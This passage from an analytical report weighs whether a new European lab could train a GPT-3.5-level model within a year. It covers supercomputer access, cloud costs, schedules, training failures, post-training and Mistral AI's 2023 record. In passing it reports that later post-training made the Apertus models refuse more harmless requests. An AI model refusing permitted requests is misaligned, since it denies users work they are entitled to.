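A lab aiming for GPT-3.5's level now would spend a much larger share on staff, because its compute is cheap. Cottier and colleagues assumed a median cost of $330,000 per person per year, based partly on pay at Google. At that rate, a team of 20 costs $6.6 million a year, at least 30 times the cost of the 10²³ FLOP run. European pay is probably lower, but even at half that rate, salaries would be the largest item in the budget.

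### Europe's public supercomputers

Most of Europe's large public supercomputers belong to a network run by the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and national governments buy them together. According to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026), the network had 30,324 GPUs in service that January, with another 27,104 expected soon.

The table covers four EuroHPC machines and two national ones, Jean Zay and Alps. It shows how much of each machine a lab would need to finish a run in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

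| Machine | Country | Training chips | Share for 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Share for 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jean Zay | France | 1,456 H100 | 58% | 2.2% |
| Leonardo | Italy | about 13,800 A100 | 19% | 0.7% |
| LUMI | Finland | about 11,900 MI250X | 18% | 0.7% |
| MareNostrum 5 | Spain | 4,480 H100 | 19% | 0.7% |
| Alps | Switzerland | about 10,800 GH200 | 8% | 0.3% |
| JUPITER | Germany | about 24,000 GH200 | 3.5% | 0.1% |

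The GH200 combines a CPU with a GPU of the same generation as the H100. LUMI's MI250X comes from AMD, Nvidia's main rival. The 40% figure is optimistic for the MI250X because developers write most training software for Nvidia's chips first.

Labs had far fewer machines to choose from in 2023. Leonardo and LUMI were running, but MareNostrum 5 opened only that December, Alps followed in 2024 and JUPITER in 2025. Until Jean Zay received its H100s in 2024, its best chips were 416 A100s, which together would have taken 178 days to complete a run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP.

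### How a lab gets time on them

EuroHPC JU gives successful applicants a fixed number of GPU-hours to use within a set period. It offers several kinds of access, with very different waiting times. The table combines details from LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories*, Granted's copy of one of the calls, and *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, a guide by IT4Innovations, the Czech national computing centre.

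| Access mode | Size | Longest allocation | Wait for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small, for beginners | – | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | – | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Over 50,000 GPU-hours | 12 months | 10 working days after a twice-monthly cut-off |
| AI for Science | – | 6 months | 1 month |
| Regular | – | 12 months | 4 months |
| Extreme Scale | Extremely large | 12 months | 6 months |

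The first three modes are for companies. Start-ups and other small firms pay nothing, while larger companies can buy time at commercial rates. Researchers can apply for AI for Science. The Extreme Scale call is open to applicants from science, industry and the public sector, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call open*. EuroHPC JU says British and Swiss applicants are eligible for the EU's share of time on the older machines.

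Fast Lane is just large enough for the cheapest run in the cost table. That run needs 5 × 10²² FLOP, which takes 35,000 GPU-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation and 47,000 at 30%, leaving little or nothing for experiments. A lab aiming for 10²³ FLOP has to apply for Large Scale access, which EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* limits to one year.

The monthly limit may be more important. On MareNostrum 5, a Large Scale project can receive up to 4,644,864 GPU-hours in total but only 339,000 a month, so a one-year project can use about 4.1 million. That is more than twice what the GPT-3.5 estimate requires, but the monthly cap is equivalent to only 464 H100s running around the clock, about a tenth of the machine. A lab that ran 1,536 chips at once would reach the cap in nine days and then have to wait for the next month.

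| Final run on MareNostrum 5 | Time at the monthly cap |
|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5.3 months |
| 8 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.7 months |
| 10²³ FLOP | 6 days |

A new project cannot get even this at the moment. According to Granted's copy of the call, MareNostrum 5 and the GPU part of LUMI are closed to new allocations because of exceptionally high demand. Leonardo and JUPITER are the obvious alternatives. Leonardo's A100s are slower, so 10²³ FLOP would take about 223,000 GPU-hours there.

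EuroHPC JU has also awarded computing time through contests. The Next Web reported that four start-ups, chosen from 94 proposals, won the Large AI Grand Challenge in 2024 and shared €1 million and 8.8 million hours on LUMI and Leonardo over 12 months. An equal share would have been 2.2 million hours. If those were GPU-hours on Leonardo, they would have been enough to train a model with about 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the best figure for 2023.

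A larger contest, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, followed in February 2026. It offered one winner up to 2.5% of all EuroHPC computing capacity for a year to train a model equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Counting the machines in service and those due soon, 2.5% is about 1,400 GPUs, almost as many as Mistral AI planned to rent in 2023. If they were all as fast as an H100, they could do about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, seven times the estimate for GPT-3.5. The European Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA. Because only one project could win, a new lab can't build its plan around a prize like this.

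### AI Factories and gigafactories

An EU AI Factory is a supercomputer suited to AI, plus the staff, data and training courses that help companies use it. EuroHPC JU has selected 19 sites and expects the largest to have around 25,000 advanced chips each.

In January 2026, six of these 19 factories were offering existing systems, including MareNostrum 5 and LUMI, while they arranged replacements or upgrades. Another ten were waiting for new systems. The other three relied on JUPITER, which was about to enter full service; Daedalus in Greece, which was still being installed; and Alice Recoque in France, which EuroHPC JU was still buying.

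By October, JUPITER was running, and two companies, OVHcloud and Domyn, were trying to train frontier-class models on it. The manufacturer Bull was assembling Alice Recoque alongside LUMI-AI, a new Finnish machine, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *French supercomputer maker Bull doubles output to boost Europe's AI ambitions*. Bull expects to deliver Alice Recoque, which has 94 racks, in stages from the end of 2026. Its factory can make 12 racks a month after doubling its output, so this order takes nearly eight months of production.

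The gigafactories would be much larger but are further from opening. In July 2026 EuroHPC JU invited bids for up to seven. Four would have at least 75,000 AI chips each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The winning companies will build and run them, and EuroHPC JU and several governments will buy computing time, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The headline investment is €30 billion, but Open Future found that the EU had firmly committed only about €1 billion.

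The original deadline for bids was 12 November 2026. In October, the EU postponed it to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). In early November, EuroHPC JU gave bidders for the medium-sized sites until 4 February 2027, but kept the 3 December deadline for the large ones. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that governments needed more time to complete their budget procedures.

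Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called the delay very regrettable and hoped projects could start within a year, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). The Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027. Rzeczpospolita's *Europa zbuduje siedem gigafabryk AI. Polska chce zgarnąć jedną z nich* reports that the first phase should start within 18 months, which could mean the second half of 2028, so a lab whose year starts now can't count on using one of these AI gigafactories.

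A gigafactory would also be far larger than this job needs. A 10²³ FLOP run would take less than an hour on 75,000 chips as fast as an H100, if the lab could use them all at 40% utilisation. Gigafactories have to be justified by frontier models and by running AI for large numbers of users.

### Renting from a cloud company

A cloud company can give a lab sole use of a block of chips for the length of a contract, without requiring a scientific application. The lab still needs a supplier that has the chips and will rent them to a new customer.

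Mistral AI said in its 2023 *mistral.ai strategic memo* that training a competitive model required at least an "exa-scale" cluster, one capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, for a few months. The start-up had negotiated prices with large cloud providers and planned to work with European ones as they expanded their services for training models. But it depended largely on the big American clouds until 2026, according to FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL mobilise 705 millions d'euros pour son data center*.

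The cost of compute can depend more on the length of the contract than on the length of the run. Renting 1,536 H100s for a full year comes to 13.5 million GPU-hours, or $27 million at $2 an hour, more than seven times the cost of the 49-day run. The lab can use the remaining time for experiments, further models and serving customers, but a start-up has to find the money before it has anything to sell.

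A lab that rents from an American company can still meet the strict definition of success, which requires machines in Europe and European control of the lab, because American clouds have data centres in Europe. A lab that also wants a European provider has more choice than it had in 2023. Nscale and Aker are building a 230-megawatt site at Narvik in Norway, and Mistral AI now rents out chips itself. A Paris data centre will house one of the largest European installations of Blackwell, Nvidia's successor to the H100's generation, according to Telecompaper's *Global Switch announces high-density Nvidia Blackwell deployment in Paris data centre*. Most of the chips in these data centres come from Nvidia, so choosing a European provider doesn't end the dependence on an American supplier.

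### Owning the machines

In March 2026 Mistral AI borrowed $830 million for a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. The Decoder's *Mistral AI borrows 830 million dollars to operate a new data center* lists 13,800 Nvidia GB300 GPUs and 44 megawatts of capacity. Techzine's *Mistral raises €723M to expand its AI infrastructure* reports that seven banks provided the loan, that it was the company's first debt for infrastructure, and that the data centre was due to open in the second half of 2026. CzechCrunch's *ChatGPT z Paříže se přejmenoval a do kasy přiteklo 72 miliard* reported that the company had a 40-megawatt hall running near Paris by September.

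Mistral AI now has far more compute than it needs to train a GPT-3.5-level model. The GB300, a Blackwell-generation chip, is considerably faster than the H100. Even if it were only as fast, 13,800 of them at 40% utilisation could repeat the estimated GPT-3.5 run in five and a half days, or complete a 10²³ FLOP run in five hours.

A new lab shouldn't copy this. The loan alone comes to about $60,000 per chip, or $3.8 million for the 64 chips that would be enough for the 2026 run, while renting 64 H100s for that run costs $140,000 to $210,000. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that using it for the final run cost only $40 million, including energy. They also found that training costs based on cloud prices were about twice as high, on average, as those based on spreading the purchase price over the chips' life. They estimated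 that the chips lose about 28% of their value each year. Owning chips is therefore cheaper per run, but only for a company that can keep them busy for years.

Building a data centre also takes too long for a one-year project. In Poland it takes 49 months on average, about 25 of them spent waiting for permits, appeals and approvals, according to an industry association cited by Rzeczpospolita. Even in France, Mistral AI's plans changed. FrenchWeb reported that Fluidstack, the company's original partner at the Paris site, had withdrawn.

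Mistral AI is building data centres for customers as well as for its own training. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that five large organisations, including the chip-equipment maker ASML and the shipping company CMA CGM, have signed up for several years of capacity that Mistral AI hasn't built yet. CzechCrunch adds that Microsoft's cloud customers will also use Mistral AI's data centres. Mistral AI wants 200 megawatts in Europe by the end of 2027, including 23 megawatts at Borlänge in Sweden, and up to one gigawatt by 2030, according to Dagens PS's *Rekord*.

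### What held a lab back in 2023, and what does now

In 2023 a start-up's most dependable source of chips was a commercial cloud provider, usually an American one. Public supercomputers had enough chips, since a run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP would have taken up about 6% of Leonardo for 90 days. But getting access in time was difficult. EuroHPC JU (2024) set 15 April as that year's first cut-off for AI projects, and winners could start in June, so a company founded in spring 2023 would have received its chips after its year had ended. It could have applied to EuroHPC JU's general research calls instead, but if decisions took four to six months, as they do today, it would have waited for up to half its year.

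A small company can now use either route. If it applies for Large Scale access by the cut-off on 15 December 2026, it could have a decision by early January and pay nothing for the chips. It can also rent 64 H100s if it would rather not depend on reviewers.

Europe therefore now has enough chips to train a model at this level. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, but a 10²³ FLOP run needs a few dozen chips for a few weeks. Continuous access to public machines is still a problem. Usage caps and competing projects can prolong a run, and a lab that uses up its hours on failed attempts has to apply for more.

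A lab that rents chips from a cloud provider is limited by money, most of which goes to staff. At the pay Cottier and colleagues assume, each month of delay costs about $550,000 for a team of 20, more than twice the cost of the final training run.

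## Fitting the work into twelve months

The Swiss model Apertus has the best-documented calendar of any European project. According to Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, the core of the work took about eight months. Preparation began in 2024 and intensified in early 2025. Pre-training ran from March to early August, and the team released the models in early September. The larger model, with 70 billion parameters, took about three of those months and 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 63 times the 10²³ FLOP that a lab starting now should plan for. But unlike a new company, the Apertus team already had staff and a supercomputer when it started.

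Other main runs took between one and four months. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center needed 36 days of effective training for its 2-billion-parameter Salamandra model and 49 for the 7-billion one. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) estimates about 215 days for a 40-billion version. *BLOOM* (2022) reports a run of about three and a half months on 384 A100s. Meta's OPT-175B took 63 calendar days, according to *OPT-175B*, a web page of figures about the run.

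The plan below is for a company that has its money on the first day, aims for 10²³ FLOP and rents 128 H100s.

| Months | Work | Can overlap with |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Hiring, chip contract, text collection and filtering | Trial runs, once the first chips arrive |
| 3–4 | Small trial runs, then a short test at full size | Filtering, preparation of post-training examples |
| 5–6 | Main run | Post-training experiments on an open model |
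| 7 | Post-training | Evaluation |
| 8 | Final evaluation and release | – |
| 9–12 | Reserve | – |

Three months for hiring is a guess based on notice periods, which are commonly up to three months in France and Germany. The founders can prepare text in the meantime. Much of that is quick once the software works. With the best settings, converting the whole Apertus collection into tokens took about 60 node-hours, or 15 hours on four servers. Deciding which text to keep takes longer because it depends on trial runs.

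The lab can start the main run before it has all its text. While training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta added newer web pages and more non-English text, and reduced the share of text later found to be poor, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). But the evaluation software has to work before the trial runs, or the lab can't compare them.

At 40% utilisation, the main run would take 23 days on 128 chips, but figures in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) suggest it would take longer. Training the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model on another 4 trillion tokens, about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, took 225,000 GPU-hours. At 40% utilisation it would have taken 135,000, so utilisation was about 24%, partly because the Swiss machine limits the power each chip can draw. At that rate, the new lab's run would take 38 days. Scheduling two months for it leaves room for interruptions, and the four-month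 reserve is long enough to repeat the whole run.

### How small runs predict a large one

A lab can afford only one or two main runs, so it tests its choices on small models and extrapolates. For Llama 3, Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP. At each budget it compared several splits between model size and amount of text, and noted which gave the lowest prediction error. The best number of tokens D grew with the compute C as

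D = A × C^0.53

where A is a constant, so ten times the compute called for 3.4 times as many tokens. Extended to Meta's full budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the fitted curve recommended 402 billion parameters. Meta chose 405 billion.

Benchmark scores are harder to predict, because small models often do no better than guessing. The probability a model gives the correct answer may rise from 10% to 20% while the model still picks a wrong one. Meta therefore made the forecast in two steps. It first used compute to predict the probability the model would give the correct answers, which improves smoothly, and then converted this probability into a score using a curve fitted to its small models and the older Llama 2 models. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast was only slightly too low, although the final run used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest trial.

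A lab aiming for 10²³ FLOP has a much smaller gap in compute between its tr

ial runs and its main run. A trial with 10²¹ FLOP, a hundredth of the main run's compute, takes about 700 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation, or five and a half hours on 128 chips. A dozen such trials would add 12% to the compute needed.

Trials also help to set the learning rate. A rate that is too low wastes compute because the model learns slowly, while one that is too high can make the training error shoot up. Trials can expose bad text too. For *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) left out parts of the Pile, an open text collection, that seemed to make training unstable in a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

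Small runs can mislead, though. For Apertus 1.5, small trials favoured doubling the earlier peak learning rate, but this did not work in the 8-billion-parameter run. It is hard to say how much damage the learning rate did by itself, because the run was also missing the best English web pages, the mathematics and the code. The team had spread its text across personal folders with no master list, so the launch scripts missed those parts. The training error on text eventually recovered but the benchmark scores didn't, and the team started again with the old learning rate and the complete text. The restarted stage took 44 hours on 1,024 chips. A lab with 128 chips would need 15 days to redo it.

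For the 70-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues tested learning rates on the model itself, starting from a saved copy. Within tens of billions of tokens they had a reliable answer, which was to double the old rate, even though doubling it had failed on the smaller model. The plan therefore includes a short test at full size. For an 8-billion-parameter model that will read 2.1 trillion tokens, a 20-billion-token test uses about 1% as many tokens as the full run.

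A dataset's value can also change with model size. When Meta added the GSM8K training problems at the end of pre-training, its 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24% on similar problems, while the 405-billion-parameter model barely improved.

### Hardware failures and restarts

During training, all the chips work in step, so one broken chip can stop the whole job. The lab then restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state, and loses any work done after that copy was saved. Failures become more frequent as a lab adds chips, so the fairest comparison is GPU-hours per interruption. The table shows this figure, calculated from Zhang and colleagues, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, *TrainMover* (2024), and the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024).

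| Run | Chips | Interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 1–2 GPU failures a week | 32,000–65,000 |
| OPT-175B, whole run | 992 | About 105 restarts for hardware in 63 days | 14,000 |
| OPT-175B, one two-week period | 992 | Over 40, from all causes | 8,000 |
| A typical 1,024-chip job at Meta | 1,024 | One every 7.9 hours | 8,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 466 in 54 days | 46,000 |

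At these rates, a run of 70,000 GPU-hours would stop between one and nine times. A run of 1.81 million GPU-hours, the central estimate for GPT-3.5, would stop roughly 30 to 220 times. Hardware failures are therefore a minor problem for a lab that starts now, but they could have taken up much of a small team's time in 2023.

The time lost per failure depends mostly on how much of the recovery is automatic. OPT-175B needed 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP. At the speed Meta reported, its chips could have done that in about 33 days, so the run lost up to 30 days. If the hardware restarts caused the whole delay, each one took about seven hours. The true figure is probably lower, because the reported speed was a maximum and the run also had problems with its training error. Llama 3.1 405B was interrupted 466 times, but staff had to intervene significantly only three times. It spent over 90% of its time on useful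 training, so each interruption lost less than 17 minutes on average.

A failed chip usually crashes the job or makes it hang. The OPT team paused the run, tested the servers, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. It replaced over 100 servers in two months. The BLOOM team kept four spare servers ready. A chip that slows down without failing is harder to find, because the whole job slows down with it and no error appears. Meta wrote tools that helped its engineers find the most likely causes.

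Frequent checkpoints reduce the loss, but saving them also takes time. The Young–Daly formula gives the best interval between checkpoints:

interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

If saving takes two minutes and the job fails every 7.9 hours, the lab should save about every 44 minutes. The Apertus team used this formula and saved every 250 training steps, or roughly every 24 minutes on 4,096 chips. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a developer that lost a lot of progress to restarts. A month later, the developer saved more often while training a 123-billion-parameter model and lost much less.

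Some faults appear only at scale. Coles and colleagues describe a defect in an Nvidia software library that made large jobs almost certain to crash at the start but was hard to reproduce in tests. The engineers installed a newer version of the library. Training speed was also uneven because other users' jobs were competing for the same disks, so the team moved its text to faster storage. In the reinforcement-learning software, two programs on one server sometimes picked the same network port. The chance of this was about 0.6% in a small job and 78% in a job on 256 servers. A lab with 16 servers will avoid many of these problems.

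Shared machines also cause delays. A storm interrupted the lake-water cooling of the Swiss supercomputer during the first Apertus project. During the second project, other work needed the entire machine for about two weeks, so Apertus could train only at night and at weekends. Once the Barcelona cluster opened to other users, every restarted Salamandra job had to queue.

### Sudden rises in training error

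Training error normally falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. It sometimes jumps and may then come back down by itself. If it keeps rising, the model is losing what it has learned and the lab has to intervene.

In the OPT run, the numbers inside the model's last layer also tended to grow sharply at the same time, and the loss scale, a multiplier that keeps very small corrections from being rounded to zero, tended to collapse. The team went back to a checkpoint from before the trouble, lowered the learning rate and continued. Early in the run, it also lowered the limit on the size of a single correction from 1.0 to 0.3, which helped. The team tried a simpler training algorithm too, but switched back because progress soon stalled.

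Each of these restarts discards the work done since the chosen checkpoint, and choosing the checkpoint takes judgement. Zhang and colleagues looked for a point where the loss scale was still healthy and the last layer's activations were about to fall.

Sudden jumps in training error had become less of a problem by 2024, at least for Meta. Llama 3.1 405B had few of them, and none required intervention. Meta attributes this to its training recipe. It published the recipe, including the learning rates and batch sizes, so a new lab can start from settings that worked.

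### Post-training

Supervised training followed by preference training is enough for a GPT-3.5-level assistant. Mistral AI used these two steps for Mixtral, and Jiang and colleagues report that its assistant version scored 8.30 on MT-Bench, practically level with the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

Supervised training works like pre-training, except that the model learns to predict only the answer to a given question. It needs little compute. For example, training an 8-billion-parameter model on three passes through a million 500-token examples takes 7.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 24 minutes on 128 H100s at 40% utilisation. Recent projects use much more data. Xu and colleagues used 159 billion tokens for the smaller Apertus 1.5 model, including images, audio and long worked solutions, but that is still less than 1% of the tokens used in its pre-training.

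For preference training, Mistral AI used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better of two answers more probable relative to the worse one. It compares the model with a frozen copy from before this step and minimises

loss = −log σ(β × (log r₊ − log r₋))

Here r₊ is the probability the model being trained assigns to the better answer, divided by the probability the frozen copy assigns to it, and r₋ is the same ratio for the worse answer. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, often set to 0.1, controls how far the model can move from the copy.

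At the start both ratios are 1, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the better answer becomes 1,000 times more probable and the worse one 1,000 times less probable, σ rises to 0.80 and the loss falls to 0.22. Such large changes are possible because the probability of an answer is the product of hundreds of token probabilities. As the loss on a pair falls, further training on that pair changes the model less. For 100,000 pairs with two 500-token answers each, this step would take about two minutes on the same 128 chips.

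The plan still allows a month, because each step can damage something that worked before, and finding the damage takes more staff time and testing than computing power. After supervised training, the smaller Apertus 1.5 model's score on finding information in very long texts fell from 61.5% to 18.9%. The team then trained it further on long texts, which raised the score to 59.5%. Later stages made the models refuse more harmless requests. Meta put Llama 3 through several rounds of supervised and preference training.

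A lab can reach GPT-3.5's level without the reinforcement learning that produces today's reasoning models. For a lab that wants to go further, *Magistral* (2025) describes how Mistral AI trained a reasoning model this way.

### Starting from another lab's weights

A lab could skip the main training run by downloading an open model and training it further. Training Llama 2 70B on another 100 billion tokens, in Finnish for example, would require 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, a twentieth of what Meta used to train the model, so it would take weeks instead of most of a year.

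A finished model ends its training at a very low learning rate, and learning much that is new requires raising it again. When Xu and colleagues continued training their own earlier models, they found that raising the rate made the models worse at text until the team lowered it again at the end.

The licence determines what the lab may do with the resulting model. Mixtral and Apertus use Apache 2.0, which allows changes and commercial use. Llama 2's licence also allows commercial use, but companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released need Meta's permission.

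A model made this way can be a good product, but it doesn't satisfy either wording of the question. Continuing from the lab's own weights is different because the lab also did the original pre-training, but the year then has to include the time spent on the original model. Otherwise, an established lab could present an update as a new model built in two months.

### Distillation

Distillation mainly saves human work. *EuroLLM-22B* took questions from public datasets, used several open models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models, to answer them, and used another model to pick the best answers. Together with material from other public collections, this produced 10.6 million examples. Writing that many answers by hand, at ten minutes each, would take about 1,000 person-years.

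The student model can also learn unwanted behaviour. For Apertus 1.5, training on other models' worked solutions raised mathematics scores by 7 to 18 points but lowered instruction-following scores by 12 to 14 points, mostly because about a quarter of the model's own solutions ended in endless repetition. The team therefore kept worked solutions only for problems that an earlier version of the model had failed eight times in a row. The finished models also sometimes claim that another company made them, although the team had checked its post-training data for such claims.

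The terms for training on a model's outputs are stricter than those for using its weights. OpenAI forbids customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models, and Llama 2's licence forbids using outputs to improve other language models. Llama 3.1's licence allows it, but the new model's name must begin with "Llama". In 2023 the best teacher model was GPT-4, so a careful start-up had few legal options. Start-ups now have many open models to choose from, all far better than GPT-3.5.

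A distilled model still meets both wordings if the lab did the pre-training itself. That seems right when the lab used another model's outputs only in post-training, because most of the knowledge that MMLU tests comes from pre-training. If another model wrote most of the pre-training text, the result would be much weaker evidence of what the lab could do alone, and a forecaster who cares about independence should explicitly exclude that case. Mistral AI showed that a European lab can do without this help, at least for reasoning, by training Magistral Medium without outputs from earlier reasoning models. It then trained the smaller Magistral Small on Magistral Medium's outputs.

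### How many people, and how experienced

Published author lists suggest a few dozen people are enough. The OPT paper has 19 authors and the Mixtral paper has 26. Apertus 1.5 names a core team of 23 and more than 90 other contributors, including engineers at the supercomputing centre. Author lists are a rough guide, since they may omit people who kept the machines running and include people who helped only briefly. A start-up that rents from a cloud company pays it to do some of the work of running the machines, so a team of 20 is reasonable.

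In 2023 there was a good argument that experienced people were scarcer than chips or text. The main training run is too expensive to practise, and papers rarely explained how to tell a harmless jump in training error from one that ruins the model. Mistral AI's team fits this argument, since at least four people co-wrote both the Mixtral paper and the paper on Meta's first Llama model. Experience also helped the Apertus team. Two network problems in its second project resembled problems from the first, and the engineers solved them faster.

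But the first Apertus project is also evidence against the argument. Universities and a public computing centre trained a 70-billion-parameter model, which Coles and colleagues call the first of that size in academia. They could build on Nvidia's open training software and on other developers' published recipes, which are much more detailed than they were in early 2023. They weren't beginners, though, and engineers from Nvidia and HPE, the computer's manufacturer, helped them. Experience also didn't prevent the missing text in the second project, a mistake the team would have caught with a simple checklist.

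Experience probably now affects how long the work takes more than whether a lab can do it. If a new lab hires two or three people who have run a training job lasting several weeks, they can teach the rest of the team during the trial runs. Without them, the lab will probably use most of its four-month reserve.

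## Mistral's 2023 forecast and its result

In the spring of 2023, Mistral AI had not yet built a model. It forecast in a memo to investors that at the end of the year it would train a family of models able to beat "ChatGPT 3.5 and Bard March 2023 by a large margin", along with every open-source model. Bard was Google's chatbot.

Mistral's forecast is more specific than most pitches because it includes a date and named rivals. But the company didn't specify which version of ChatGPT it meant, as it did for Bard, or how big a margin would count as large.

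The plan relied on computing power, data and the founders' experience. It called for an exa-scale cluster for a year, for which Mistral AI was about to reserve 1,536 H100s from September and a smaller number over the summer. Besides scraping the web, the company planned to license high-quality data with help from investors who were also European content providers, and it expected this to make its models much better than Meta's Llama. Its boldest claim was that the founders' experience would make training 10 to 100 times as efficient as public methods.

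Even in its sales pitch, Mistral did not expect to catch OpenAI in the first year. It treated GPT-3.5 as a starting point and planned to raise another 200 million in the third quarter of 2024 to train models that exceeded GPT-4.

### The money and the doubts

In June 2023 investors put €105 million into Mistral's seed round, a start-up's first sale of shares. *A.I. company raises record $113 million just a month after being founded* (Taylor, 2023) reported that this was the largest seed round on record in Europe. The American firm Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round, according to The Next Web (2023). Other backers included Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, the French billionaire Xavier Niel, the advertising company JCDecaux and the French state investment bank Bpifrance.

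The first employees had started work only days earlier. Smith and Lewin (2023) reported in *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral* that some people saw a possible European rival to OpenAI, while others were reminded of the huge sums that inexperienced founders of grocery-delivery companies had raised in 2021. Taylor quoted a fund manager who thought AI hype in general was starting to "smell like the dotcom era".

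In *‘The economics of trading equity for compute are not great’*, Smith (2023) reported that by September experts were questioning whether start-ups could compete with big technology companies at training large models, and whether it made sense to sell shares to pay for computing time. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, partly shared the second doubt, as the article's title shows.

The financial worry was reasonable, but there was less reason to doubt the model than there seemed. Renting 1,536 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each would have used about a quarter of the seed money, and that cluster could have done the estimated GPT-3.5 run in 49 days. The founders had also done this kind of work before. Mensch had co-written the Chinchilla paper at DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had led work on Llama at Meta. Someone who did this arithmetic in June 2023 should have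 given Mistral AI good odds of reaching GPT-3.5's level, though the arithmetic didn't support its promise to beat that level by a large margin.

### Eight months from founding to Mixtral

Sources disagree about when Mistral AI began. École Polytechnique's *Mistral AI, the French AI nugget co-founded by two X alumni* (2023) gives February 2023, and SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI releases open-source language model with 7B parameters* (2023) gives May. The company itself gives April, which is the best answer. Both articles also point to April, since the École Polytechnique article, dated 10 December, puts the launch eight months earlier, and the SiliconANGLE article, dated 27 September, puts it five months earlier.

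| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Founding |
| 5 June | First employee |
| 13 June | Seed round |
| 27 September | Release of Mistral 7B |
| 11 December | Announcement of Mixtral 8x7B and of a second funding round |

Mistral AI put Mixtral's weights online at the end of the week before the announcement, which came exactly 27 weeks after the first employee started. Even if the company was founded in February, the announcement came well within twelve months.

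Mistral AI's first model, Mistral 7B, has 7.3 billion parameters. The company's *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023) describes three months in which the company assembled its team, rebuilt its training software and designed a data pipeline from scratch. The company told Smith that the model took about 200,000 GPU-hours. At the $2 to $2.50 an hour that Smith cites, the compute cost $400,000 to $500,000.

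The model was good for its size but well short of GPT-3.5. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2023) reported 60.1% on MMLU, ten points below GPT-3.5, and 30.5% on HumanEval. Much of the design work went into making the model efficient to run. In each layer, a token can use information from only the previous 4,096 tokens, which saves memory and time. But each layer can pass information on by up to another 4,096 tokens, so 32 layers give a theoretical reach of about 131,000 tokens.

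Mixtral reuses most of Mistral 7B's design. It has the same number of layers and tables of the same size, but each layer has eight experts where Mistral 7B has a single block. It also drops the 4,096-token limit, so attention can cover the full context of about 32,000 tokens. Building Mistral 7B was therefore useful preparation for Mixtral. The company was already training much larger models when it released Mistral 7B.

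### Mixtral against GPT-3.5

Jiang and colleagues published the comparison below in their Mixtral paper. The Arena ratings come from a leaderboard dated 22 December 2023, which the paper reproduces.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral | Mixtral's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70.0% | 70.6% | +0.6 |
| HellaSwag | 85.5% | 86.7% | +1.2 |
| ARC Challenge | 85.2% | 85.8% | +0.6 |
| WinoGrande | 81.6% | 81.2% | −0.4 |
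| GSM8K | 57.1% | 58.4% | +1.3 |
| MBPP | 52.2% | 60.7% | +8.5 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.32 | 8.30 | −0.02 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 1117 | 1121 | +4 |

On these figures, Mixtral matched GPT-3.5. Most of the differences are too small to mean anything. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about 0.8 points, which is more than Mixtral's lead. Its four-point lead in the Arena corresponds to 50.6% of the votes. Mixtral clearly beat GPT-3.5 only on MBPP, the programming test.

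That is not a large margin compared with GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5, which was 16.4 points on MMLU. Two young American companies also did better than Mistral AI, according to the scores in *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its Gemini models. Inflection-2, from the start-up Inflection, scored 79.6% on MMLU. Grok 1, from Elon Musk's xAI, which like Mistral AI was founded in 2023, scored 73.0% on MMLU and 63.2% on HumanEval.

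Mixtral beat the other open models on the Arena leaderboard, as Mistral AI had promised. Its lead over the next two was small, at 11 points, or 51.6% of the votes, although Jiang and colleagues call it the best open-weights model there "by a large margin".

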